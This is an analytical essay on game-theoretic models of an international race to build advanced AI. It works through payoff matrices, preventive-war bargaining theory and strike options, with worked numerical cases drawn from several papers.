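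These cases show how the model might apply, but they are weak evidence for it. In the missile race, the United States acted on a false estimate of its rival. States in the model may be ignorant, but their estimates are right on average, and they cannot bluff. Building more missiles is also different from building less safe ones. In the two nuclear cases, the states had another reason for their behaviour because, according to the article, a nuclear programme risked international retaliation. The model does not include retaliation, so it cannot separate that motive from the effect of information.

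The atomic bomb is the paper's example of rising decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists still published important results. By 1942, American officials could forecast fairly well how long the work would take. Spending on the bomb grew to 0.4% of national income by 1944, and the United States tested it in 1945 although some physicists still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. This fits the model, but the United States had also entered the war between 1940 and 1942, which gave it more reason to hurry regardless of how decisive it thought the bomb would be.

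### What the models took from the theory of war

Trager and his co-authors took several elements of their models from the study of international conflict. Enmity corresponds to research on long-standing rivalries, and secrecy is a central topic in the study of war. The formula for winning the race also comes from models of war, where m measures the advantage of attacking. But in both race models, these elements affect only how much risk a state takes with its own technology.

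The extended versions of these models also lack a strike option, a move that lets the laggard attack or sabotage the leader's project, and they don't let the states negotiate over the prize. Stafford and colleagues consider disasters that harm only the state responsible, a technology that nobody can ever fully master, and races with more than two states. Emery-Xu and colleagues add the loser's tests and differences between governments, and vary the level of enmity.

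The draft comes closest to including an attack, because Stafford and colleagues define deployment broadly enough to include using a new cyberweapon against a rival's financial institutions. They also observe that a frustrated laggard's reasons for deploying early resemble those for a preventive attack, since its prospects are getting worse and it acts while it still has a chance. Yet a state in their model can attack only with the technology it is racing to build. A laggard cannot bomb a data centre with the aircraft it already has, set the leader's knowledge back by a level, or start a war that would hurt both sides. The only joint loss in the model is a disaster, and there is no separate conflict cost, meaning the loss that a war or strike causes each side whoever wins.

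Emery-Xu and colleagues give two reasons for leaving out bargaining. They argue that the rewards of such a race may be so large, and the change in power so sudden, that it makes little sense to treat the outcome as a division of shares, and that states control the risks of their own research much better than they control the outbreak of war. This is a good reason to study accidents separately, but a weaker one for leaving out bargaining. In Fearon's theory, a very large prize narrows the bargaining range but does not remove it, and a large, sudden power shift is exactly what may make a declining state prefer to fight now. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a rival might attack to prevent such a shift, but they chose to study other risks.

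The historical record doesn't settle whether the omission matters. As Emery-Xu and colleagues report, early studies found that rapid arms build-ups often came before wars, while later ones found this only for some kinds of race. Sample (1997) found that most arms races made conflict more likely, but not those that involved nuclear build-ups or bitter rivals. All these studies concern states that built more weapons of existing types. A race for a technology that could make a rival's whole arsenal obsolete may carry a different risk of war.

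Secrecy also works differently in these models than in Fearon's theory. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, a state that does not know its rival's capability chooses its safety level based on the average rival. The harm comes later, if the winner's technology causes a disaster. In Fearon's theory, secrecy can cause war by leading a state to demand too much, as A did in the earlier example because it did not know how much war would harm B. This danger requires an offer that the other side can refuse by fighting, and neither race model contains one. Research on arming before negotiations does include such offers. Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), whose work Emery-Xu and colleagues review, argue that states keep their capabilities secret to get better terms, even when this makes war more likely.

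Disclosure can therefore reduce one danger while increasing the other. Suppose two rivals in a decisive race learn that they are equally capable. They no longer disagree about each other's strength, which removes one cause of war. But each now sees that sacrificing a little safety could win the race, so an accident becomes more likely. If they learn instead that one of them is far ahead, the leader can be more careful, and the risk of an accident falls. But the laggard has learned how far its position is likely to decline, which may give it a reason to attack soon if it can. A race model without a strike option includes only the effect on accidents. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that later models should let states choose what to disclose, spy on each other and make agreements, and they point to work by Stafford and Trager on sharing technology with laggards, but they do not suggest adding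 the option to attack.

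## Entering war as a cost in the payoffs

The simplest way to bring war into a race model is to subtract its expected cost from the payoff of racing. No player in such a model decides to attack. The expected conflict cost, k, is the probability that racing leads to war multiplied by the damage a war would do. If racing makes war 25% likely and a war would reduce a state's payoff by 12, k is 3.

### Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt or chicken

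Suppose two states each choose once between racing and restraint. If both hold back, each gets 3. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 1. Leaving war aside, each state does better by racing whether its rival holds back (5 instead of 3) or races (1 instead of 0). The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, in which both states race and get 1 each, though both would prefer the 3 they would get from mutual restraint.

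Now suppose both states lose k whenever either races. If the rival races, racing is still better by 1, because the state loses k either way. Racing against a rival that holds back now yields 5 − k, which is less than the 3 from restraint if k is above 2. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are then both equilibria, and both states prefer mutual restraint. This game is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone.

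In a stag hunt, each state's choice depends on how likely it thinks the other is to hold back. If k is 3, a state does better to hold back when it puts that chance above 1/2. The threshold falls to 1/3 if k is 4 and to 1/10 if k is 11.

The game changes if k is subtracted only from the payoffs of states that race. A restrained state then gets 0 against a racing rival, as it did without war. If k is between 1 and 2, racing is better against a restrained rival but worse against a racing one, because 1 − k is below 0. This is a game of chicken with two equilibria, in each of which one state races and the other shows restraint. If k is above 2, restraint is the best choice whatever the other state does.

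| Conflict cost k | Both pay if either races | Only racers pay |
|---|---|---|
| below 1 | prisoner's dilemma | prisoner's dilemma |
| 1 to 2 | prisoner's dilemma | chicken |
| above 2 | stag hunt | restraint is best whatever the other does |

A real war would probably fall between the two columns, since a state outside the race would suffer too, though perhaps less. If its loss is three-quarters of a racer's, the game is a stag hunt for k between 2 and 4, and for k above 4, restraint is always best. If its loss is less than half of a racer's, the game is chicken for some range of k. The prediction therefore depends on both how bad the war would be and how much of the loss a state avoids by staying out of the race.

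*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which only the racers bear the cost. Two players who always develop unsafely would get 68 each if nothing went wrong, compared with 59 each for two who always develop safely. But an unsafe player risks losing everything, and once that risk exceeds about 13%, both players would do better if both developed safely.

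When k falls on both states, it makes no difference to a state whose rival is already racing, because that state suffers k whether or not it races too. Tan's finding that a worse AGI disaster doesn't deter deployment rests on the same reasoning, which Tan contrasts with a nuclear standoff. A state that refrains from a nuclear first strike can expect to survive, so the damage from retaliation counts only against striking. If a first strike had an 80% chance of disarming the enemy and retaliation were its only drawback, the prize would have to be worth at least a quarter of the damage from retaliation to justify striking, and doubling that damage would double the prize required.

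### What the cost stands for in three models

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue against an American race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. For the sake of argument, they accept the racers' premise that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and they draw three dangers from that premise. Such an AI would threaten the rival's nuclear deterrent, giving the rival a reason to attack the project before it is finished. If its makers lost control of the AI, no army could stop it. And the few people who did control it could overthrow the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

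They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. In their payoff matrix, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and mutual racing 1, while a state that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. (The table prints each pair of payoffs in the reverse of the usual order. Read in the usual order, it would make restraint best whatever the other state does, which contradicts the text.) The numbers are illustrative and combine war, loss of control and concentrated power, with no separate value for any of them.

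With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too. Katzke and Futerman infer that treaty verification could be far from perfect, because the trust required falls as the gap between the payoffs from mutual restraint and mutual racing widens. That is true only if the danger also makes racing alone less attractive. If a rival's project would harm a state equally whether or not the state raced too, a greater harm would widen the gap without reducing the trust required.

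Another example in the same paper shows how counting war can change the decision to race. The United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, leading to either loss of control or Chinese military dominance, which the United States regards as equally bad. It therefore races. This calculation leaves out war. If racing also carried more than about an 11% chance of an equally bad war before the project was finished, the United States would hold back instead.

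*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the American research organisation RAND, models two countries that each develop AGI either at a baseline pace or at an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk. The country that gets AGI first receives A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each is equally likely to be first. If only one accelerates, the other comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either country accelerates, c is subtracted from both countries' payoffs.

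Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25. Two baseline countries expect 6 each. A country that accelerates alone expects 8 − c, so it gains only if c is below 2. In general, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if c is below (0.5 − x)(A − B) and a stag hunt if c is above that value. Abraham and colleagues add that even when the danger is large enough to make restraint stable, the United States and China would each need a way to verify what the other is doing.

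Their c covers several dangers: misuse of AI to make weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, and instability between great powers. The gap between A and B separately represents subordination to the winner. Because both countries incur c even if the careful country wins, c fits a war caused by rivalry better than an accident with the winner's AI. But they incur it only when AGI arrives. A preventive attack would come earlier and might stop AGI from arriving, which the model rules out.

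The timing matters more in the repeated version of the game, where AGI may arrive in any round and countries earn something from lesser progress until it does. With the values above and c at 1, a single round is a prisoner's dilemma. But if each country must keep to one pace throughout and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving per round, both can stay at the baseline as long as a baseline country earns at least 0.11 more per round than it would by accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, it has to earn at least 1 more. The model leaves out the possibility of war in each round, which would further reduce the payoff from accelerating before AGI arrives.

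*Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, the model of a moratorium introduced at the start, does not include war. C is the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence, on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1. W, the size of the winner's advantage, represents subordination. The appendix derives how large C must be before each country prefers to pause, and the paper concludes that a moratorium can be in a country's own interest if that country is worried enough about loss of control.

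| Model | What racing may cost | Result of mutual restraint | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katzke and Futerman | war, loss of control, concentrated power | nobody builds superintelligence | stag hunt |
| Abraham and colleagues | misuse, loss of control, great-power instability | one country builds AGI with lower risk | prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt |
| *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* | loss of control | one country builds superintelligence safely | depends on C, W and the lead |

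### Holding back while the rival races

In the RAND model, restraint is never the best reply to a rival that accelerates, however large c is, because the careful country still bears c in full and lowers its chance of coming first. Abraham and colleagues also dismiss the game of chicken as unrealistic, since in their model it would require a negative c, meaning that acceleration made both countries safer. But that requirement follows from their decision to apply the same c to both countries. If c fell mainly on the country that accelerated, chicken could arise with a positive c.

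In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, by contrast, a country can lower the danger by pausing alone, because it may still win, and its AI would then be safe. Suppose W is 1, so that the loser gets nothing, and the other values are as before (a racing country has a 15% chance of disaster, and σ is 0.15). For two equal countries, the formulas give a race if C is below about 1.1 and a stag hunt if C is between about 1.1 and 3.9. Above 3.9, each country pauses even if the other races. If W falls to 0.5, these limits drop to about 0.05 and 1.4.

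With a lead of 0.15, both countries race if C is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 2.1, the leader pauses and the laggard races, because the laggard's chance of winning would otherwise be poor. The paper calls this case Subversion. Above 2.1, both pause.

The paper argues that governments increasingly fear loss of control. It cites a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatories, a declaration by 28 countries later that year, and the AI safety institutes that several governments then set up. These are signs of concern, but they don't measure how a government weighs loss of control against losing to its rival, and the thresholds depend on that weighing. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a summary from the same university group, treats whether the conditions hold today as a separate question.

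A moratorium in this model also doesn't remove the motive for war, because mutual pausing makes the race safe but someone still wins it. At a lead of 0.15, the laggard has a 27% chance of winning, so with W at 1 its expected payoff is 0.27. If it had even odds in a war for the same prize and fighting reduced its payoff by 0.1, it would expect 0.4. In Fearon's terms, the laggard would need a better offer than the moratorium. The same problem arises in the RAND model if B is low, because one country gets AGI whatever the two countries choose. It doesn't arise in *The Manhattan Trap*, where restraint means neither state builds superintelligence.

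### A war that nobody chooses

A fixed k is a reasonable way to represent a war that starts by accident, such as after a false alarm, but a poor way to represent a preventive attack. In the example with the shared cost, a restrained state whose rival races gets −3 if k is 3, and would get 0 without war. If the racer has no reason to start the war, the restrained state must be the attacker, yet on these payoffs it would be better off staying at peace. The matrix includes the attacker's losses from war but not its possible gains, such as the chance of stopping the rival's project. Including those gains requires making attack a move in the game.

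The size of the lead should also affect the chance of war. Katzke and Futerman argue that China might not risk an attack if it thought it was likely enough to win the race. Suppose war lowers each state's payoff by 12, as before, and the chance of war is 25% if one state races alone but only 5% if both race and stay close. Racing alone then yields 2, restraint against a racer −3, and mutual racing 0.4. The game is still a stag hunt, but a state now needs to be at least 77% confident that the other will hold back before it does the same, compared with 50% when the chance of war was the same in both cases. Using one average probability would therefore make restraint look easier than it is.

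A fixed k also stays the same whatever the states offer each other. When one state races alone and k is 3, the racer expects 2 and the other expects −3. If the racer gave the other state 1 in exchange for peace, the racer would have 4 and the other would have 1. Both would prefer this to the risk of war, so under Fearon's theory a modeller has to explain why they don't agree to it. They might have a commitment problem, because the racer could take back what it gave once it had a decisive advantage, or they might have private information. The matrix includes neither, so the model assumes war without explaining it.

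Secrecy doesn't affect k either, although a state cannot deliberately attack a project it doesn't know about. Katzke and Futerman argue that rivals will keep pace if spies can steal the American project's results, and may turn to force if spies cannot, but neither possibility affects their matrix. Patell and Guest's signalling games address part of this problem by letting the weaker state see how the stronger one behaves before it decides whether to start a preventive conflict.

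A government that took the matrix literally could also draw the perverse conclusion that it should make war more likely or more destructive. In the example, either change always strengthens the case for restraint, just as greater damage discourages a first strike in a nuclear standoff. But if the states race anyway, raising k from 0 to 3 lowers each state's payoff from 1 to −2. The government cannot learn from the matrix which equilibrium will result, or whether a measure such as protecting data centres would make an attack less likely.

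### What a simple matrix can show

Abraham and colleagues say they wanted a "mathematically neutral" model in which policymakers could compare strategies. The main argument for such a simple model is that two people who disagree about racing can use it to check whether they differ over the size of the danger, the value of being first or how much acceleration improves the odds.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post from August 2026, sets the value of no one building superintelligence at 0, victory at W and a loss of control at −D. If q is the chance that the winner loses control, racing against a restrained rival is worth (1 − q)W − qD, which is negative if q exceeds W/(W + D). If a loss of control is nine times as bad as victory is good, the race is therefore a stag hunt whenever q is above 10%. The harm of losing, which people who think a race is unavoidable often point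 to, doesn't appear in the formula because a rival that has stopped cannot win.

Fear of losing still matters, because the more a state fears losing, the more confident it must be that its rival will hold back before it does the same. Let W be 1, D be 9 and q be 20%, with each side equally likely to win if both race. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a state should hold back once it is 44% confident that its rival will. If losing is three times as bad, it must be 62% confident. A negotiator would respond to this fear with better verification. If a state would race even against a rival that it knew had stopped, verification would not help, and the agreement would have to change what the state stood to gain.

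Whether losing is irrelevant depends on what restraint means. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, a larger W makes a mutual pause harder to sustain, because a country that pauses may still lose to a rival that has also paused. Anyone proposing a treaty therefore needs to say whether it would prevent the technology or only slow it down.

Papers also disagree about whether the payoffs should include the dangers of racing at all. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, on the grounds that defeat by a more capable rival is an immediate danger and misaligned AI a later one. Safety work slows progress and adds nothing to this payoff, so each state cuts it to the minimum. Adding a large enough cost of war or disaster could change that result. A later RAND paper, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial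 General Intelligence* (2026), makes an extension of this kind and finds that cumulative risks such as misuse and proliferation could create conditions for cooperation.

None of these matrices is fully neutral, however. With k at 3 in the first example, the states face a stag hunt if both bear the cost, but have no reason to race if only racers bear it. The modeller chooses who bears the cost before doing any algebra, and for war that choice amounts to a claim about who would attack whom and what the attacker would suffer in return.

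## Testing whether a shift in power makes war rational

In Fearon's account of preventive war, a declining state fights because its rival cannot credibly promise to be generous later. A fixed conflict cost leaves out this motive for attack. Fearon formalized the argument, and *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) generalized it. In an AI race, the laggard is the declining state because the leader's military power may jump once it has the technology.

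### The general condition

Powell wanted a theory of war that didn't depend on private information. In models where private information is the only cause of war, a fully informed state always makes whatever concessions it takes to satisfy a dissatisfied rival, because peace avoids the losses from fighting and the state that makes the offer keeps that gain. Powell thought this was a strange explanation of the war in 1939. As British leaders learned what Hitler wanted, they became more willing to fight him. A few days before the war, the Foreign Secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he saw no way of accommodating a demand for land in the east.

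In Powell's general model, two states divide a stake of 1 in every period. Either can use force to secure a share for good, which destroys some of the value, and neither can bind itself to a future division. The rising state can give up the whole stake now. In later periods it will never accept less than it could then get by fighting, so it can credibly promise only what is left over. The declining state therefore fights if

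F > 1 + δ(T − R).

F is what the declining state would get by fighting now, T is the value of the whole stake from the next period on, and R is what the rising state could get by fighting in the next period. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next period.

Powell showed that the same condition covers all three of Fearon's commitment problems. When striking first brings an advantage, a state that keeps negotiating gives that advantage to its rival, which shifts power toward the rival. When the dispute is over a source of power, such as a mountain pass, conceding it also shifts power toward the rival.

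### A worked case

Let δ be 0.9. Holding the whole stake forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The laggard has a 0.5 chance of winning a war fought now and a 0.05 chance of winning one fought in any later period. The winner keeps the stake permanently, and a war reduces the laggard's payoff by C once, whoever wins.

Fighting now is worth 0.5 × 10 − C, or 5 − C, to the laggard. Fighting one period later would be worth only 0.5 − C. If C is above 0.5, the laggard will then prefer getting nothing to fighting, and the leader can keep the whole stake. If C is lower, the leader will have to give the laggard 0.5 − C in total to prevent a war. The most the leader can add today is the whole of the present stake, so the best peaceful path is worth

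1 + 0.9 × (the larger of 0 and 0.5 − C).

If the cost of war, C, is at least 0.5, peace is worth at most 1 to the laggard. War is worth 5 − C, so the laggard fights if C is from 0.5 up to, but not including, 4. It also fights if C is below 0.5. At a C of 0.2, for example, war is worth 4.8 and peace at most 1.27. The laggard therefore fights whenever war would cost it less than 40% of the value of holding the whole stake for ever.

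War leaves both sides worse off than a permanent division of the stake could. Suppose C is 3 and war also costs the leader 3, so that war now is worth 2 to each. A permanent division that gave the laggard 30% of the stake would be worth 3 to the laggard and 7 to the leader, and any permanent share for the laggard between 20% and 80% lies inside the bargaining range. But after one period the laggard would lose 2.5 by fighting, so the leader could take back the 30% without risking war. The leader would hand over the whole stake for one period to avoid a war, but that is worth only 1 to the laggard, less than the 2 it would get by fighting now.

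Fearon points out that the laggard has a commitment problem too. If it could commit to fighting in the second period unless it still received 30%, the leader would agree to those terms, because peace would then be worth 7 to the leader and war only 6.5. No first-period attack would be necessary. But the threat isn't credible, because the laggard would do better by accepting nothing than by fighting.

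Fearon's own inequality gives too high a threshold for these numbers. His condition for war is δp₂ − p₁ > C(1 − δ)², where p₁ and p₂ are the leader's chances of winning before and after the shift. This puts the threshold for C at 35.5 instead of 4, but no laggard would fight a war worth 5 if C were 35. The formula fails because it assumes that the leader's later demand leaves the laggard exactly as well off as fighting would. Once C is above 0.5, that demand would exceed the whole stake.

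### Who makes the offers, and what war settles

In Fearon's model the rising state makes the offers, which gives the leader everything saved by avoiding war. *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (2021) also has the rising state make the offers, and there too war can be avoided only if it would cost the declining state enough. In Powell's example of preventive war, the declining state makes the offers. If war costs each side C, the leader could get 9.5 − C by fighting in the second period, so a laggard that makes the offers can claim the remaining 0.5 + C. Peace is then worth 1 + 0.9 × (0.5 + C) to the laggard, which fights only if C is below about 1.9. Below that figure, war occurs no matter who makes the offers. Between 1.9 and 4, whether war occurs depends on bargaining power, which modellers often assign without comment when they decide who moves first.

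In Powell's model, fighting destroys a fraction d of the stake. Very patient states go to war when the shift in the odds of winning is larger than d/(1 − d). If war would destroy a fifth of the stake, a shift of more than 0.25 is enough. In the worked case the shift is 0.45, which leads to war unless fighting would destroy more than about 31% of the stake.

The case also assumes that the leader can concede no more than the present stake. When C is 1, war is worth 4 to the laggard, so the leader would have to hand over four periods' worth of the stake at once. A state with other things to give, such as territory, might manage this. In an AI race the obvious concession is the technology, but handing it over would also change the odds of a later war.

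The assumption that war permanently settles the dispute is harder to defend for an attack on a research project, because the leader might rebuild. If victory gave the laggard the stake for only five periods and nothing afterward, war now would be worth about 2 − C, and the laggard would fight only if C were below about 1.

### Slower shifts and shorter leads

The table gives the cost of war below which the laggard fights, for different values of its chance of winning after the shift. Its chance before the shift is 0.5 in every row. Where the laggard makes the offers, the cost of war is the same for both sides.

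| Laggard's later chance | Leader makes the offers | Laggard makes the offers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4 | 1.9 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 1.2 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 0.2 |
| 0.42 | 2.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.45 | never fights | never fights |

When the leader makes the offers, a fall to 0.4 is as dangerous as a fall to 0.05. If war costs nearly 4, the laggard's later threat to fight is worth almost nothing in either case. This is a reason to distrust the leader-offers version for small shifts. It predicts war over a ten-point change in the odds even when war would cost the laggard more than a third of everything at stake, while a model with more equal bargaining would not predict war in that case.

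The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. If the fall from 0.5 to 0.05 takes five equal steps, one per period, and the leader makes the offers, the threshold drops from 4 to 3.1. With six steps it is about 1.8. With nine, the laggard never fights, because its loss in each period is small enough for the leader to compensate from the present stake.

Krainin (2017), in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, showed that slow but persistent shifts can also cause war, sometimes only after a delay. Patience is one reason. If δ is 0.99 instead of 0.9, holding the stake for ever is worth 100, and the nine-step fall leads to war at once if C is below 49. The present stake is only 1% of that total, so it can't make up for even a small step down in power.

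The laggard may delay its attack if everyone knows that the odds will stay even for one more period before they collapse. It has no reason to fight yet, so it accepts a small payment and attacks in the last period before the collapse, provided C is below 4. Earlier concessions do not help the leader, because the laggard can keep them and attack anyway.

The lead might also be temporary. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage in AI short-lived. Patell and Guest add that rivals might expect to catch up or gain some other strategic advantage, in which case American assurances would need to last only until then. Suppose the laggard's chance falls to 0.05 for a time and then returns to 0.5. If the leader never attacks, the laggard doesn't fight over a lead of one period. It fights over a lead of two periods if C is below 1.3, five periods if C is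 below 2.9, and ten if C is below 3.5.

But a leader that expects to lose its lead is itself a declining state. Suppose the lead lasts one period and war costs each side 2. Attacking during that period gives the leader an expected payoff of 7.5. Waiting gives it 7.3, because it keeps the whole stake for one period and then has to bargain at even odds, so it attacks. The laggard foresees this. It expects 3 from fighting at once and a negative payoff from waiting, so it strikes first, though it would have waited if it could have trusted the leader not to attack. A short lead therefore reduces the danger only if the leader cannot or will not use it to make its dominance permanent.

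Powell also describes how war can occur without a shift in power. A state must keep spending money to deter a rival, but could stop if it destroyed the rival. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States either to war or to some form of dictatorship. When states are very patient and attacking brings no military advantage, at least one prefers war if fighting would destroy a smaller share of their joint resources than the two together spend on defence. If each spends 10% of the joint total, at least one would prefer a war that destroyed less than 20% of it. The mechanism could apply to an expensive AI race in which neither side ever gets far ahead, and where the usual test for preventive war would show no danger.

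### When the loser may not survive

So far, the worst outcome considered for the laggard is getting nothing. Patell and Guest consider a worse one, which they call trampling, where a state uses a decisive strategic advantage to threaten another country's survival. They think a government that feared trampling strongly enough might accept a risk of nuclear war to prevent it.

Whether a threat to the laggard's survival makes war more attractive depends on whether defeat would also destroy it. Suppose the laggard values its survival at 10, the same as holding the whole stake forever. If a dominant leader would certainly destroy the laggard, but the laggard would survive losing a war, it fights whenever C is below 13. If defeat would also destroy it, half the value of its survival counts against fighting now, and the threshold falls to 8.

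The threshold falls much further if trampling is possible but not certain. Let r be the chance that the leader tramples the laggard if there is no war, and suppose again that defeat means destruction.

| Chance of trampling under peace (r) | The laggard fights if C is below |
|---|---|
| 100% | 8 |
| 50% | 3.5 |
| 20% | 0.8 |
| 10% | never fights |

The break-even point is about 56%. Below that, fear for its survival makes the laggard less willing to fight, because war is the greater threat. Patell and Guest list three things a rival might doubt: that AI can yield a decisive advantage, that the United States is on course to get one, and that it would want to use that advantage for trampling. A rival that gave each of these a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would put r at 12.5%.

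A threat to a state's survival is therefore not enough to make attacking rational, because attacking a nuclear power also puts its survival at risk. Katzke and Futerman argue that when survival is at stake, no realistic commitment between states can change the relative payoffs. That is plausible for a promise that a leader with nothing left to fear could break. But the threatened state must still compare its probability of survival if it attacks with its probability of survival if it doesn't. The size of the loss only magnifies the difference between them.

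### Delaney's argument about superintelligence

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* (Delaney, September 2025) applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence. Delaney considers both of Fearon's main causes of war but gives more weight to the commitment problem. Delaney estimates that a state that alone developed superintelligence would be more than 50% likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage, perhaps by outgrowing the rest of the world, building new kinds of weapons or undermining its rivals' ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. When a state breaks a treaty, other countries normally punish it by restricting trade or military cooperation, but by definition they could not restrain a state with a decisive advantage. Its rivals would have to rely on its goodwill to remain sovereign, so it might be rational for them to attack first. Delaney calls this pre-emptive war, though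 the usual term in security studies is preventive war.

Delaney credits essentially the same argument to Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, whose *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compares a state that alone has superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs, and warns that the mere pursuit of such power could tempt rivals to act "before their window closes". Delaney is more explicit that the situation is intolerable because the state with superintelligence cannot guarantee that it would trample nobody and would share the wealth. If it could, Delaney argues, other states would find that far more attractive than risking a nuclear war.

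The argument fits one part of the condition very well, because a decisive advantage would take the laggard's later chance of winning close to zero, as in the worked case. The other parts need separate support. The shift must be fast compared with what the leader can concede along the way, and the laggard must still have a reasonable chance of winning when it decides. If its present chance is only 0.2, the laggard fights only if C is below 1. At 0.1 or less, it never fights, because getting the whole stake for one period is worth at least as much to it as war. A laggard therefore has no motive to fight if it was always weak or if it waits until the leader is already dominant.

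The shift also has to be likely enough to make war rational. Suppose the leader's project brings a decisive advantage with some probability, and otherwise leaves the odds even. If that probability is 50%, the laggard fights when C is below 3.2, and if it is 25%, the laggard fights when C is below 1.9. Below about 12%, the laggard never fights, however small the losses from war.

The most important disagreement about the essay is therefore over how likely superintelligence is to give a decisive advantage. One reader replied that, after investigating the question, he put the chance at under 10%, mainly because it is so hard to eliminate a rival's ability to retaliate. The worked case contains no preventive war at that figure, but it does at Delaney's if the leader is sure to reach superintelligence first and C is below 3.2. Delaney and this reader could therefore disagree about war even if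 they agreed on every step of the bargaining theory.

Whether a government attacks depends more on what it believes about the shift in power than on the shift itself. The same reader expected governments to be sceptical of a decisive advantage, and another thought that even superintelligence would look mostly like a harmless commercial product, with military uses that grew slowly and attracted little notice. If so, a rival might not attack even when the condition held. Conversely, a government that wrongly believed in a decisive advantage could start a war to prevent a shift that would not have happened.

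Delaney proposes greater transparency about AI capabilities but admits that it could alarm a rival instead of calming it. Transparency could not prevent the war in the worked case, where neither side has secrets. In other cases, it would make war less likely if the laggard was overestimating the shift in power, and more likely if the laggard was underestimating it.

### Could a richer future buy off the laggard?

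One objection is that AI might make the stake much larger. Rendall and colleagues mention the possibility that rapid growth would promote peace and largely remove scarcity as a source of conflict. If everyone could be rich, the laggard should prefer a small share of an enormous economy to half of a ruined one.

The arithmetic supports this objection if the leader can be trusted. Suppose the stake is ten times as large from the second period on under peace, but a war now would prevent that growth. Fighting is worth at most 5 to the laggard. A peaceful leader could match that value by giving the laggard the whole stake in the first period and only 4.4% of it in each later period. Without growth, the later share would have to be 44%.

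But the leader must still be willing to share the stake once it is dominant, whatever it promised earlier. If the laggard's chance of winning falls to zero, it can expect no share of the stake, even if the stake is ten times larger. Peace is then still worth 1 to the laggard, and the threshold for war stays at 4.

The objection is stronger if the laggard keeps a little power. If it has a 0.05 chance of winning a later war over the larger stake, it can expect 5 − C from fighting, and a leader that wants peace has to concede that much. The laggard then never attacks in the first period. In the worked case, this result requires roughly ninefold growth, or about 44-fold growth if the laggard's later chance is 0.01. So the prospect of abundance can prevent a war over a large advantage but not over a decisive one, which is the case that worries Delaney.

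Growth can also make war more attractive if the winner gets to enjoy it. If the stake grows tenfold whether or not there is a war, fighting now is worth 45.5 − C to the laggard, and the threshold rises from 4 to 44.5. *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* describes the reverse effect, in which trade barriers shrink what the states divide and so may weaken the declining state's motive to attack. A real war over AI would probably fall between the two cases. It could destroy data centres and delay the growth for years, but the winner might still rebuild.

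A dominant leader might also keep paying because it would hardly miss 4.4%. The model excludes this by assuming that each extra unit of wealth is worth as much to a rich state as to a poor one. The best version of the objection is that very rich states may care little about becoming richer, and so have little temptation to stop paying. But the laggard would then be relying on the leader's character, which Patell and Guest doubt is stable. Governments change, and people who have never held such power may want different things once they have it. Patell and Guest also point out that growth weakens promises backed by money, because a penalty that looks very large today could be trivial to a state that AI has made many times richer.

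## Giving the laggard the option to strike

In the worked example of preventive war, the leader could change its offer to the laggard but not how fast its own power grew. In an AI race the leader also chooses its pace, and it may choose a different one if the laggard can attack. A modeller can include this choice by having the leader set its pace first and then letting the laggard decide whether to strike.

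### One race, solved twice

Suppose the leader can go fast or slow. If nobody interferes, going fast gives the leader 10 and the laggard 0, while going slow gives the leader 6 and the laggard 4. Without a strike option, the leader goes fast because 10 is more than 6.

Suppose the laggard can strike after seeing the pace. A strike lowers each side's payoff by K, whether or not it succeeds. K is the loss from a strike that has happened, while k in the earlier matrices also reflected how likely war was. The strike succeeds with probability 0.8, in which case each side gets 5 − K. If it fails, each side gets its payoff from the chosen pace, minus K.

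The laggard moves last, so the solution starts with its decision. Against a fast pace, striking gives it 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 − K = 4 − K and holding back gives it 0, so it strikes if K is below 4. Against a slow pace, striking gives it 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 4 − K = 4.8 − K and holding back gives it 4, so it strikes only if K is below 0.8.

The leader can anticipate this. If it expects a strike, a fast pace is worth 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 − K = 6 − K, and a slow pace is worth 5.2 − K.

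| K | Leader's payoff from going fast | Leader's payoff from going slow | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 4 | 10 (no strike) | 6 (no strike) | fast pace, no strike |
| 0.8 to 4 | 6 − K (strike) | 6 (no strike) | slow pace, no strike |
| below 0.8 | 6 − K (strike) | 5.2 − K (strike) | fast pace, strike |

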